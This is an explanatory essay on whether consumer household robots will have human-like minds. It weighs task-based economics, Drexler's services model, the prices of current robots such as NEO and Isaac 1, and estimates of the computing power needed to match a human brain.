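# Will consumer robots think like people? The argument from task needs and the cost of general cognition

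## What the argument claims

Consumer robots are robots that companies sell or rent to households, from vacuum cleaners to humanoids. According to an economic argument, makers have no reason to give these robots minds like people's, because households buy a robot for the work it does, that work requires only limited ability, and ability beyond that costs money. The argument opposes many people's expectation that the more advanced robots will end up with minds like ours.

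A robot vacuum such as the Roomba finds its way around the furniture, picks up dust, returns to its charger and does nothing else. NEO, a humanoid robot from the robotics company 1X, is five feet six inches tall and costs $20,000. 1X wants it to fold laundry, unload the dishwasher and water the plants, although Merritt (2026) reported in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that it still needs help. Rosie, the robot maid in the cartoon series *The Jetsons*, does similar chores but also has moods, opinions and a fondness for the family. NEO looks much more like Rosie than like a Roomba, but if the argument is right, its successors' cognition will still be closer to the Roomba's.

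Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Households pay for a robot because of the tasks it does.
2. Each of those tasks needs only limited ability.
3. Ability beyond what the tasks need costs money, both to develop and to run.
4. Human-like cognition is far beyond what the tasks need.
5. So makers will not build human-like cognition into consumer robots.

The conclusion follows less directly than it seems to. The premise about limited ability concerns individual tasks. Folding a towel doesn't require general intelligence, but a robot with limited ability still might not be able to do everything a household asks of it over ten years. The premise about cost depends on makers being able to leave out the surplus ability. If the cheapest way to make a robot that folds towels also gave it many other abilities, the surplus would add no cost. "Far beyond" is also ambiguous. It could mean that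 human-like cognition is more of the ability that chores require, or that it is a different kind of ability that chores don't require at all.

### Four kinds of ability, and what a robot displays

Much of the confusion here comes from words like "intelligent" and "human-level", which cover at least four different things.

- *Task-scoped capability* is just enough ability to do a stated set of tasks acceptably.
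- *General capability* is the ability to do a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody prepared the system for, by whatever internal means.
- *Human-like cognition* is thinking that resembles a person's in range and character, including motives, emotions and a sense of self.
- *Brain emulation* is a computer simulation that reproduces the working of a particular brain, or of a human brain in general.

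A system can have each of these without the next. The Roomba has task-scoped capability but no general capability, and adding more chores would not by itself make its capability general. Weave Robotics opened preorders in July 2026 for Isaac 1, a $7,999 home robot for sorting laundry, making beds and tidying rooms, according to PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). Isaac 1 would show general capability if it succeeded at a chore that Weave never prepared it for.

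The engineer Eric Drexler gives an example of general capability without human-like cognition in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes a large pool of specialised AI services behind a single interface, including one that builds new services. The pool as a whole could take on almost any request, yet no part of it would need life goals or a self. Human-like cognition without brain emulation exists so far only in fiction. One example is Rosie, who thinks like a person although nobody in the story copied a brain to make her.

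How a robot presents itself is separate from all four, because a robot can talk like a person without thinking like one. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included supportive emotional relationships with users and conversations as long as possible. Those objectives don't require the chatbot to feel anything. A robot with a person-like face doesn't even need a useful body. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, described a bodiless NEO head that would sit on the mantelpiece and run the household's devices. In a press release, 1X credits the software behind NEO with "human-like understanding", which could mean general capability, human-like cognition, or neither.

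A robot can also have more general capability than it shows. Suppose a maker put a very capable general model in a vacuum cleaner and blocked every request that did not concern floors. The owner would see an appliance and have no way to tell that the general capability was still there.

### What is inside a household robot

Engineers often divide a robot's software into two layers. The slow *planning layer* decides what to do, for example to collect the clothes from the bedroom floor and then carry them to the washing machine. The fast *action layer* turns each decision into motor commands for the arms, hands and legs. A person-like conversation tests at most the planning layer, whereas picking up a sock depends heavily on the action layer.

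A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, like those behind the leading chatbots and agents. Robot makers have first used general AI in the planning layer. The research group Epoch AI expects robots to make more use of off-the-shelf language and vision models to understand tasks, decide where objects belong and keep track of multi-step plans. The humanoid maker Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose, and Elon Musk has described the Grok model as a future "orchestration layer" for Tesla's Optimus robot.

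For movement, companies train *robot foundation models*, which are large models that learn from varied data and then control robots across many tasks. One type, the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. Figure uses a VLA called Helix. Another type, the *world-action model* (WAM), such as 1X's World Model, predicts how the scene in front of the robot will change and derives movements from that prediction.

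The hope is that such models will *transfer*, meaning that they will succeed with objects, homes or tasks that were not in the training data. The hardest case is *zero-shot* performance, where the robot attempts a task without any demonstrations, practice or training for that task.

*Teleoperation*, the control of a robot by a person at a distance, makes transfer hard to judge from the outside, because the human cognition behind the task is then the operator's. The order page for 1X's *NEO* gives "Get the door" as an example of what the robot does on its own, and "Laundry" as an example for "Scheduled Expert Mode", in which a 1X employee supervises remotely. On the sceptics' site The NESS (2025), Steven Novella told readers not to expect NEO to fold laundry or put away dishes without teleoperation. Nearly a year later, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то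 пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), still described a robot on sale for $20,000 that is controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

### Lee's appliances and Drexler's services

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist turned technology investor, published a short version of the argument in August 2017. Lee (2017) began with the premise that robots should make money, save money, raise productivity or entertain. Lee therefore expected home robots to resemble today's appliances and toys, such as a speaker, a television, a vacuum cleaner or an educational toy. Two of the examples came from companies that Lee's own firm had invested in. Lee also argued that consumers are sensitive to price, and that those who buy a robot with a face and a voice will expect it to have a person's abilities. Lee thought their disappointment alone would doom any company that tried to sell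 such a robot within the next decade.

Lee also argued that nobody knew how to build such a mind, a reason unrelated to buyers. Lee predicted that for decades to come robots would be unable to learn common sense, creativity or planning, and would have no self-awareness, feelings or desires. The prediction about planning has already failed, since companies now use general models to plan. Whether robots will have feelings and desires is a separate question, though Lee grouped it with planning under "general AI". Without the claim about feasibility, only the commercial case remains, and it has to hold even if somebody can build such a mind.

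Drexler's version is longer and more careful, and it concerns advanced AI in general rather than household robots. It disputes the idea that a future AI will be one unified agent with goals of its own. Drexler argues that people value AI systems for the services they provide, and that no single service needs every competence. A competitive race car, for example, cannot carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, developers who optimise a system for a task and count the cost of the resources it uses will eliminate abilities the task doesn't need.

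Suppose developers score a design by *V* − *λC*, where *V* is how well it does its tasks, *C* is the resources it uses, and *λ* is the weight they give to those resources. An ability that adds to *C* and leaves *V* unchanged lowers the score for any *λ* above zero, so developers leave it out. This assumes, as before, that leaving out the surplus ability reduces *C*. Drexler points out that designers can weight computing costs more heavily than the market does, to keep a system narrow and therefore safer. This is partly advice to designers, and a forecast of what robot companies will do can use only the part that describes how designers behave. Some current evidence fits that description. The robot tasks in commercial use, such as warehouse picking and delivery, are among the simpler ones, and Epoch AI finds that purpose-built systems already handle them well.

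Drexler accepts that meeting open-ended demand, including requests nobody foresaw, takes a general ability to extend what AI can do, but he places that ability with the developer rather than in the product. Self-driving cars are the model. The company pools the whole fleet's experience, trains centrally and sends out an update, instead of each car learning to drive on its own. *N* cars therefore gather experience *N* times as fast as one, and each bears 1/*N* of the shared cost. A home robot updated this way could gain new chores every month without being able to learn much itself.

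Drexler also distinguishes skills from motives. He grants that adaptive physical skill, which housework demands, may require training on human-like tasks in human-like surroundings, but he denies that human goals come with the skill. He argues that a system can learn any number of bounded tasks through curiosity and imitation, and that life goals do not naturally emerge from this learning. A robot could therefore learn somewhat as a child does without wanting anything for itself.

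Drexler concedes that people will probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI) anyway unless someone actively prevents it, because so many dream of doing so. The economic argument about robots can still hold if they do, but it can't rely on general AI never existing. Four years later, after large language models had arrived, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* returned to the services model and still treated general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

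### The claim that housework needs a human-level mind

Other writers have looked at the same chores and concluded almost the reverse. The Next Web's *Why ‘home robots’ are a lot further away than you think* (2022) uses the example of changing a light bulb. According to the article, changing the exact same bulb a million times is a great task for a modern robot, but changing a bulb in any random home, with its own fittings, furniture and ceilings, would require AGI, "also known as human-level AI". On this view, even a simple chore demands that intelligence because homes vary so much.

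Roboticists agree that household tasks are varied. In Ohio State News' *Why household robot servants are so hard to build*, Ayonga Hereid explains that warehouses and assembly lines are strictly ordered, so engineers can program a robot's movements in advance or mark locations with QR codes. In a home, the robot must first find the right object among many, and often has to move other things to reach it. Some household help also depends on the person receiving it. In ASME's *What the Home of the Future is Missing Today*, a researcher on robots that feed people notes that even professional caregivers take a long time to learn one patient's preferences.

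The claim that only a human-level mind can handle housework goes further than the claim that homes vary, and not everyone accepts it. Ilker Yildirim, a cognitive scientist quoted by MIT Technology Review, said only that a robot able to plan and carry out the cleaning of several rooms with a variety of tools would be significant progress toward genuine artificial intelligence. In the same article, the roboticist Maya Cakmak suggested changing the house instead, for example by putting markings that the robot could read in long hallways. That would save the premise about limited ability but cause some inconvenience to the people who live there.

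The essayist Venkatesh Rao disagrees with this argument. He rejects both the idea that a robot is just a dishwasher and the brooding androids of film. Rao compares a hand with a spanner. The spanner applies far more force, but only to nuts of one size, while a hand can turn nearly anything a little. He argues that a machine for an open, unscripted setting has to be more like the hand, because its designers can't predict what it will meet. This pushes them toward general capability and autonomy, whether or not any single task requires them.

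Rao then speculates further that a robot with hands will come to divide the world into things with handles, as people do. Its concepts, and perhaps its values, may end up close to ours. If that were right, some human-like cognition could arise as a by-product of the robot's body, even if no buyer asked for it.

At least one robot maker has a goal that sounds like the opposite of the argument's conclusion. In its funding announcement, Figure says it aims to ship humanoid robots with "human level intelligence". The phrase could mean only competence at a wide range of human jobs, so it is hard to say whether Figure disagrees with premise 5.

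### Three forecasts

The claim that consumer robots won't think like people is too vague to be proved wrong. It contains at least three predictions, and each needs a date. The roboticist Rodney Brooks sets a useful example by publishing dated predictions and scoring them in public, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). Ten years is a reasonable span, so each forecast below runs to the end of 2036.

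The **scope forecast** is that no consumer robot on general sale will have general capability. To test this, outsiders would choose a set of ordinary household tasks after the maker has frozen the software. The robot would attempt them in homes that supplied no training data, with no demonstrations and no teleoperator. The forecast would be false if a robot on sale completed most of the tasks to a standard its owner would accept. If the maker restricts the robot to a menu of chores, the testers would need a version without the restriction to find out whether it can do anything else.

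When robots train on a test task after it is published, their success shows that they can learn the task but is little evidence that they can transfer what they learned to other tasks. The roboticist Benjie Holson, for example, published a set of household challenges, including using a key and spreading peanut butter, partly to push robots beyond cameras and simple grippers. Robots did almost all of them within three months, which is impressive. Holson told Scientific American that the key and the peanut butter had seemed to require a sense of force, but that more video demonstrations were apparently enough.

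The **mind forecast** is that no consumer robot will have human-like cognition. To show that one does, investigators with access to its software would have to find lasting motives or emotion-like states that steer the robot across many different tasks, sometimes against its instructions, and that keep doing so when the conversational voice is off. Friendly talk and a sad face would not count, because they are display. There is no agreed measure of such motives or emotion-like states, so this forecast is harder to settle than the others. Even the display is difficult to get right, according to Brooks. In *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*, Hiltzik (2026) quotes him as saying that a robot that only seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog is "so much harder than most people imagine".

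The emulation forecast is that no consumer robot will run on a brain emulation, whether on board or over a network. A single product would refute the forecast if its technical documentation showed that a simulated human brain chose the robot's actions, and if the robot stopped working when engineers switched the simulation off.

A robot could disprove the scope forecast next year without disproving the other two. It would do whatever the household asked, in any home, but would have no motives of its own and contain no copy of a brain.

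## How much capability a household buyer pays for

Households pay for tasks, and a maker has to decide how many tasks a robot should do. A robot that vacuums could also mop, and one that mops could pick up the socks first. One more ability is worth adding as long as the time it saves is worth more to the buyer than the amount it adds to the price.

### The value of one more ability

Suppose an ability saves a household *h* hours a week. The household values an hour at *w* dollars and wants the robot to pay for itself within *T* weeks. The ability is then worth *w* × *T* × *h*, and the maker should add it if

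*wTh* > *p*,

where *p* is the amount it adds to the price.

*This Week in Robotic Learning #14*, a robotics newsletter, values an hour of time in the United States at $19, based on a 2020 study that randomly varied waiting times and prices for Lyft rides to see what people would pay to save time. It assumes that buyers want their money back in two and a half years (130 weeks), half of a robot's expected life. An ability that saves one hour a week is therefore worth $19 × 130, or $2,470.

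The newsletter uses a government survey of how Americans spend their time to estimate that a household does about 28 hours of chores a week. It then takes the chores that a fairly cheap robot might do and groups them by difficulty. Floors are the easiest. Moving solid objects, which would include tidying and much of the work with dishes, is harder. Laundry is the hardest because cloth changes shape. The last row of the table is an invented example of a rare job, such as changing light bulbs.

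| Work | Hours a week | Most the household should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Floors | 1 | $2,470 |
| Solid objects (tidying, dishes) | 5.5 | $13,585 |
| Cloth (laundry) | 1.5 | $3,705 |
| A job that takes ten minutes a month | 0.04 | $95 |

A maker would start with floors. The Matic, a robot vacuum, costs $1,245, about half the value of saving an hour a week, so it is worth buying. A robot for the next set of chores needs arms and costs much more. Weave's Isaac 1, at $7,999, would have to save 3.2 hours a week to justify its price. Chores involving solid objects and cloth take seven hours a week in total, so a robot that did half of that work would be worth buying. If it saved only two hours a week, it would be worth $4,940, too little to justify the purchase.

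If a household already owns a Matic and an Isaac 1 that works perfectly, for a combined $9,244, a $20,000 NEO would have to save another 4.4 hours a week to justify the $10,756 difference in price. Those savings would have to come from the 20 hours of work a week that the first two robots leave. Some of that work is cooking, where *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot abilities for Epoch AI, found the widest gap between demonstrations and the full task. At today's prices, a household that values its time at $19 an hour should probably not add a NEO.

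It should stop there because of the price, though, as there are still more chores to do. If the ability to do more of them added $1,000 to the price instead of $10,756, that ability would need to save only 24 minutes a week.

No maker would add $200 to the price of a robot so that it could do a rare job worth $95. But a home has many such jobs, and a hundred of them would be worth $9,500. If the maker has to add them one at a time, hardly any will be worth adding. If one general ability covers them all, the maker can compare its cost with the full $9,500. The calculation therefore favours narrow robots only if abilities have to be added separately, which is an engineering question.

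Rosie's fondness for the family, by contrast, is a human-like trait that saves no time, so *h* is zero and the household should pay nothing for it. Some people would pay for a robot's company, but the formula leaves this out because it covers only housework.

The *h* in the formula is the time the owner gets back, which can be much less than the time the chores used to take. If a robot does five hours of tidying a week, but its owner spends an hour correcting its mistakes and half an hour explaining what belongs in whose room, it saves three and a half hours. These losses may be large at present. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that humanoids failed at roughly 88% of household tasks in Stanford's AI Index. Slowness matters less, since, as Rivière and Denain point out, a robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner's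 time if nobody has to watch.

Richer households value an hour more highly, but they can also hire someone, so the newsletter caps the value of an hour at $40, its estimate of the hourly cost of household help. At that rate, NEO has to save 3.8 hours a week instead of 8.1. Early buyers can therefore be rational to pay prices that make no sense for most families.

### Robot vacuums and social robots

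Robot vacuums are a useful check on these numbers because they have a long sales record. By the formula, anyone who values an hour at more than $9.58 should buy a Matic. Yet according to the newsletter, robot vacuums took about 20 years to reach 13% of US homes, whereas 68% have a dishwasher and about 90% have a microwave. The newsletter suggests that many people who could afford a robot vacuum already have a cleaner who vacuums. It also leaves open the possibility that the robots may not deliver that much value. The formula is better for estimating the most a household should pay than for predicting how many households will buy.

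Robot vacuums and lawn mowers form a $10 billion market, which Rivière and Denain expect to double in five years. They see the popularity of such limited machines as a sign of strong demand for robots that could do more of the repetitive work at home. Someone who accepts the economic argument could instead conclude from the same sales that people are content with a machine that does one thing. The sales are consistent with both interpretations because no household could buy a robot that also did the laundry.

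iRobot, the company that made the Roomba famous, failed in spite of this demand. Amazon agreed to buy it in 2022, but the two companies dropped the deal in January 2024 after European regulators objected. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy, under a plan that handed it to Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that built its robots. People had not stopped wanting robot vacuums. Chinese rivals such as Roborock were selling plenty of them, often with laser mapping, mopping or self-emptying docks that iRobot was slow to match at the same price. Debt and US tariffs made things worse. The main cause was therefore competition on price and features, and the features are interesting in themselves: rivals won customers mostly by making robots better at floors, rather than by adding other chores.

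Social robots are a different case, because their makers were selling personality. Jibo, an $899 tabletop robot with no hands or wheels, could swivel, recognise faces, chat and take photographs. It reached its first buyers in autumn 2017, shortly after Kai-Fu Lee had predicted that such robots would fail because they disappointed buyers. Jibo's maker sold its assets the following year. Lee's explanation fits, but so does the simpler one that smart speakers answered questions and played music for a fraction of the price.

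Moxie was a talking robot for children, made by a company called Embodied. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through. The robot depended on the company's servers, so families faced losing a product that still worked and that some children were attached to. Embodied might not have needed the funding round if Moxie had had more paying customers, but the closure doesn't show that owners found the robot useless.

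Neither robot could do housework, so their failures are weak evidence about demand for one that can. They do suggest that a likeable personality is hard to sell on its own. Large companies have also struggled with more practical robots. The Gadgeteer's *Home Robots in 2026* (2026) found in May that Amazon still sold its wheeled Astro by invitation only, at $1,599, mainly for patrolling the house and making video calls. Samsung promised its rolling projector Ballie for the summer of 2025, missed the date and later removed the sign-up page. Samsung says it is still refining the technology, which could mean a problem with price, usefulness or both.

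### What households can buy at the end of 2026

1X opened preorders for NEO on 28 October 2025. A $200 deposit holds a place in the queue. The robot costs $20,000 with a three-year warranty, or $499 a month, and Merritt reported a six-month minimum rental. Buyers who pay the full price get priority, and 1X says it will ship subscribers' robots later. Oitzman (2025) reported in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* that the company planned to start mainly in the United States and move into other markets from 2027.

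At $19 an hour, the subscription pays for itself if NEO saves 26 hours a month, or about six a week. The same money would buy almost three visits from a professional cleaner, at the US average of $175 a visit that Rivière and Denain give. They calculate that a household that now pays for a weekly cleaner would recoup the price of a $20,000 robot in around two years, which assumes the robot could do the cleaner's job.

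NEO fell far short of that at its launch. Merritt reported that it did none of the tasks in a *Wall Street Journal* reporter's test on its own. The tasks 1X promised it would do from the first day, such as opening the door to guests, fetching items and turning off the lights, take up very little of anyone's week. Merritt listed vacuuming among the chores that needed a remote operator, though a robot vacuum at a sixteenth of the price does it by itself.

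Teleoperation can supply the missing ability for a while, but it is expensive. If 1X paid its operators $19 an hour, 26 hours of work would use up the whole monthly fee. The operators would probably also work more slowly than a person standing in the kitchen. Teleoperation makes more sense as training. Oitzman describes the operator as helping NEO learn a chore while getting it done, so 1X can hope that each chore will need less human time over time. The household, however, has to let a stranger look through cameras in its home. It also depends on the operators' hours, and The Gadgeteer asks what happens when an owner wants laundry done at nine on a Tuesday evening and no supervisor is awake.

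1X has built a factory for far more robots than it has shown in customers' homes. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* (2026) reported that the plant could make 10,000 robots in its first year, and that 1X wanted to reach more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. *1X Starts Full-Scale Production of NEO Humanoids at New California Factory*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reported that preorders had already filled the first year's capacity. But on 3 November 2026 Koetsier still called NEO "upcoming" and said the company's chief executive had promised it would reach homes this year. The people he described using parts of the robot were 1X's own staff. As of early December, delivery to ordinary customers remains unconfirmed.

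Other humanoid makers are late too. Oitzman reported in October 2025 that Figure and Tesla had announced plans to ship household humanoids by the end of 2026. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* includes a headline dated 4 December 2026 that gives 2027 as the shipping year for Tesla's Optimus.

Cheaper machines have appeared in the meantime. Weave's earlier robot, Isaac 0, combined autonomy with teleoperation, and *This Week in Robotic Learning #14* assumes that Isaac 1 does the same. The Nori A3, from a start-up in San Francisco, costs $1,688. In August, *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) described it as a robot that learns tasks and that users can customise, and warned readers that it might not be for them. Nori planned to assemble a second batch of 100 in the autumn. Enthusiasts will buy a hundred robots whatever they can do, so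 we can learn little from the A3 so far about what ordinary households want.

The following table applies the formula to these products, still at $19 an hour and assuming that a purchased robot must pay for itself in two and a half years.

| Product | Price | Hours it must save each week | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matic vacuum | $1,245 | 0.5 | On sale |
| Nori A3 | $1,688 | 0.7 | Second batch of 100 planned for autumn |
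| Isaac 1 | $7,999 | 3.2 | Preorders opened in July |
| NEO, bought | $20,000 | 8.1 | Preorders; first home deliveries promised for 2026 |
| NEO, rented | $499 a month | 6.1 | Ships after the first purchases |

The three kinds of work in the earlier table add up to eight hours a week. NEO would therefore have to do nearly all of a household's floors, tidying, dishes and laundry without help to be worth $20,000 to a family that values its time at $19 an hour.

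For some people, hours saved are the wrong measure of a robot's value. Labrador's Retriever is a set of shelves on wheels that carries meals, laundry and heavy items for people who find carrying painful or impossible. It might save them very little time, but it lets them do what they otherwise couldn't. According to The Gadgeteer, its first fleet deliveries went to care providers, and the closest thing to a version for individuals costs $1,500 plus $100 a month. The Retriever's abilities are extremely narrow, so a robot can be valuable to its buyer without being very capable.

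### Who is buying humanoids

Companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the total for the year to more than 38,000, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint summarised by HumanoidMegaHub. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, so these figures don't show that household robots have arrived. *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, likewise attributes the great majority of the increase to robots serving the public in such places.

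The totals are uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reported that, for the first half of the year, Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids and another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese vendors alone. The three groups may define a humanoid or a shipment differently.

A shipped robot may also do no useful work. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, that only a few thousand of them were working, and that most of the rest were for entertainment. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites these figures, which Zhou gave to Bloomberg. They are one person's estimate, but they fit with Counterpoint's mention of theme parks. Revenue from robots that are supposed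 to work is also small. Agility Robotics, which Nexithon Technologies credits with the longest commercial record in humanoids, took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots.

This counts against the premise that buyers pay for tasks, at least outside the home. A shop that puts a humanoid by the door is paying for attention, though not for human-like cognition, because a robot can draw a crowd by dancing. The closest parallel among household buyers is the hobbyist. *This Week in Robotic Learning #14* says that even the cheaper home robots now sell mostly to hobbyists, and that the one thing a buyer definitely gets is a conversation starter.

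### Demand for a helper that nobody has sold

A more basic limitation of past sales as evidence is that buyers had no option to buy a robot that could run the house. A family that bought a Roomba chose it over an ordinary vacuum cleaner, or over spending the money on something else. Millions of purchases of narrow machines therefore don't show that people want only narrow machines.

Households do buy general help when they hire people. A cleaner can deal with a new oven, a broken glass or a cat asleep on the ironing. The $175 visit therefore shows that people will pay for this kind of help, but not that they are paying for the cleaner's inner life. A household might well be satisfied with a machine that got the same results. But those results depend on dealing with surprises, which tend to be left out of the economic argument when chores are listed one by one.

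Rivière and Denain similarly argue that home robots, unlike factory robots, need range and robustness more than speed and reliability at each task. Nobody wants to retrain a robot after buying new pans or a different duvet. Every hour an owner spends on retraining is subtracted from *h* in the formula, so the ability to handle new pans has value even though it isn't a chore. Buyers therefore have a reason to pay for some general capability even in a robot that does only one task, such as washing up.

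Rivière and Denain give no percentages, but they say survey respondents most often request laundry folding and cleaning. They think a robot that did both unaided, with more than 90% reliability, would find a large market even at around $20,000. If they are right, a maker could do very well selling a robot that does only a few chores. But a ranking of chores shows only what people want done first, not how much they would pay for a robot that could also do the tenth chore on the list, or one that could do any chore they asked for.

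A robot that does many chores may attract more buyers than the value of the separate chores would suggest. The newsletter estimates that about 35% of the households that would benefit from a narrow robot would buy one, compared with 60% in its standard case and close to 90% for a robot that could do nearly everything. In its model, the largest gain comes as the time saved rises from two to five hours a week, and it attributes about a third of that gain to more households deciding that a robot is worth having at all. The percentages are guesses based on vacuums, dishwashers and microwaves, but the reasoning is plausible. A robot takes up space and requires trust, and a family may accept that for one that does most of the housework but not for one that only picks up toys.

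NEO's preorders are the closest we have to direct evidence of how much capability household buyers will pay for. If the aggregator's report is correct, around 10,000 people have paid a deposit on a robot whose main attraction is what it might learn to do later. That looks like demand for a general helper, although the deposit is only 1% of the price and some of these people surely want to own the first humanoid on their street. The evidence will be stronger if they pay the other $19,800, or if subscribers keep the robot after the six-month minimum, when the novelty has worn off and they know how much time it has saved them.

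## What it would cost to compute a human mind

According to the economic argument, ability beyond what chores need costs money to run. One way to test this is to estimate the hardware cost of the extreme case, a computer with the whole of a person's cognition. That cost depends on whether the computer only has to match the brain's abilities, by whatever method works, or has to emulate the brain itself, which could need billions of times as much computing.

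### Counting spikes

A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. A neuron sends signals by firing brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which reach other neurons through junctions called synapses. Each arriving spike pushes the receiving neuron a little towards firing or away from it, and the strength of that push is called the synapse's weight.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used these arriving spikes to estimate the brain's computing needs:

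operations per second = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike

An operation here is one piece of arithmetic, such as adding two numbers. Carlsmith takes the number of synapses to be between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, and the average rate to be between 0.1 and 1 spike per second. The simplest model needs one operation per spike, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's total. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 operations, to allow for the way a spike's effect changes over some milliseconds and for other complications. Learning has a similar budget, which doesn't change the order of magnitude. The range is then:

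- low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations per second
- high: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

With 10¹⁵ synapses, one spike per second and one operation per spike, the formula gives 10¹⁵ operations per second, or a million billion. Carlsmith thinks this is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He puts the chance that matching it takes more than 10²¹ operations per second at under 10%.

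These spike rates are lower than the average of 100 per second used in several older estimates. Some neurons can fire faster than that, but spikes take energy, and Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. If the average were 10 anyway, the high estimate would rise to 10¹⁸.

A model also has to calculate when each neuron fires, and the amount of computation depends on how much biology the model includes. Very simple units, like those in artificial neural networks, need about 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which imitates many firing patterns, takes 13 operations per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ operations per second in total. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electrical currents through the cell's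 membrane, needs about 10¹⁷. One research group trained a neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single, very detailed model neuron. Using a network like that for every neuron would take about 10²¹ operations per second.

How much computation a human mind would take depends heavily on how much of what happens inside a neuron matters to what a person can do. Carlsmith thinks even the Hodgkin–Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary, partly because artificial networks do complicated things with very simple units. Some of the 30 or more experts he consulted agreed, while others leaned towards higher numbers or declined to commit.

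There is good reason to suspect that counting parts gives too high a number. Carlsmith applies the same method to a V100, a graphics chip with 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, but the chip performs about 10¹⁴. Someone who used this method without knowing how the chip worked would overestimate its computing power by a factor of roughly 200,000.

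The estimate could also be too low, because it includes operations only when a spike arrives. If a computer had to update every synapse every millisecond, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second even with the simplest model.

### The retina and the energy limit

Another method estimates the computation done by a part of the nervous system that scientists understand fairly well, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that does the first processing of an image. It has about a million output fibres. Moravec estimated that each carries the results of ten edge or movement detections per second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 calculations for each detection. By this estimate, the retina does the equivalent of 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and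 a million times larger, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass or synapses, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

Moravec's estimate left out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. More recent neural networks are trained to predict the retina's spikes, and scaling up from those gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. But the networks may do much more arithmetic than the task requires. Carlsmith gives all these figures less weight than the spike count, partly because the retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain does.

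In the same 2019 report that set out the services model, Drexler made similar comparisons with programs that recognise speech, translate and classify images, and concluded that 10¹⁵ was probably enough. Such comparisons are difficult because they depend on how much of the brain a program replaces, which Carlsmith compares to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?"

Physics suggests a limit on how much computing the brain's power supply could support. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature that is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ordinary operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and leaves one, which erases at least eight bits.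 A conventional computer with the brain's power supply could therefore do no more than about 10²¹ of these operations per second.

This isn't a strict limit on what the brain does, because some kinds of computation erase very little. Still, several experts Carlsmith consulted thought that matching the brain would take far fewer operations than the number of bits the brain erases.

### Chips, watts and dollars

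Nvidia advertises that its Jetson Thor, a small computer for robots, can perform 2,070 trillion operations per second. That is about 2 × 10¹⁵, twice Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain.

The advertised speed is for 4-bit numbers, though, which can take only 16 values, and it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough to represent synapses. With 8-bit numbers and no skipping, Thor does about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, half the middle figure.

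Thor uses up to 130 watts, and Nvidia launched the developer kit at $3,499 in August 2025. The table below uses that price and the 8-bit speed. The price may be higher or lower at the end of 2026, but even a doubling would matter little because the low and high estimates differ by a factor of 10,000.

| Estimate for matching the brain | Operations per second | Thor computers | Power | Hardware price |
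|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹³ | 1/50 | 2.6 watts | $70 |
| Middle | 10¹⁵ | 2 | 260 watts | $7,000 |
| High | 10¹⁷ | 200 | 26 kilowatts | $700,000 |
| Probable ceiling | 10²¹ | 2 million | 260 megawatts | $7 billion |

At the middle estimate, the hardware would use 13 times as much power as a brain. That is a lot for a battery, but at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it non-stop costs only about a dollar a day. The $7,000 of hardware would be a large but not absurd part of the price of a $20,000 humanoid. Such hardware has also become much cheaper. In 2020 Carlsmith gave a price of about $10,000 for a V100, which performs 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the ten needed for 10¹⁵ operations per second would have cost $100,000. Part of the fall since then comes from the switch to 8-bit numbers.

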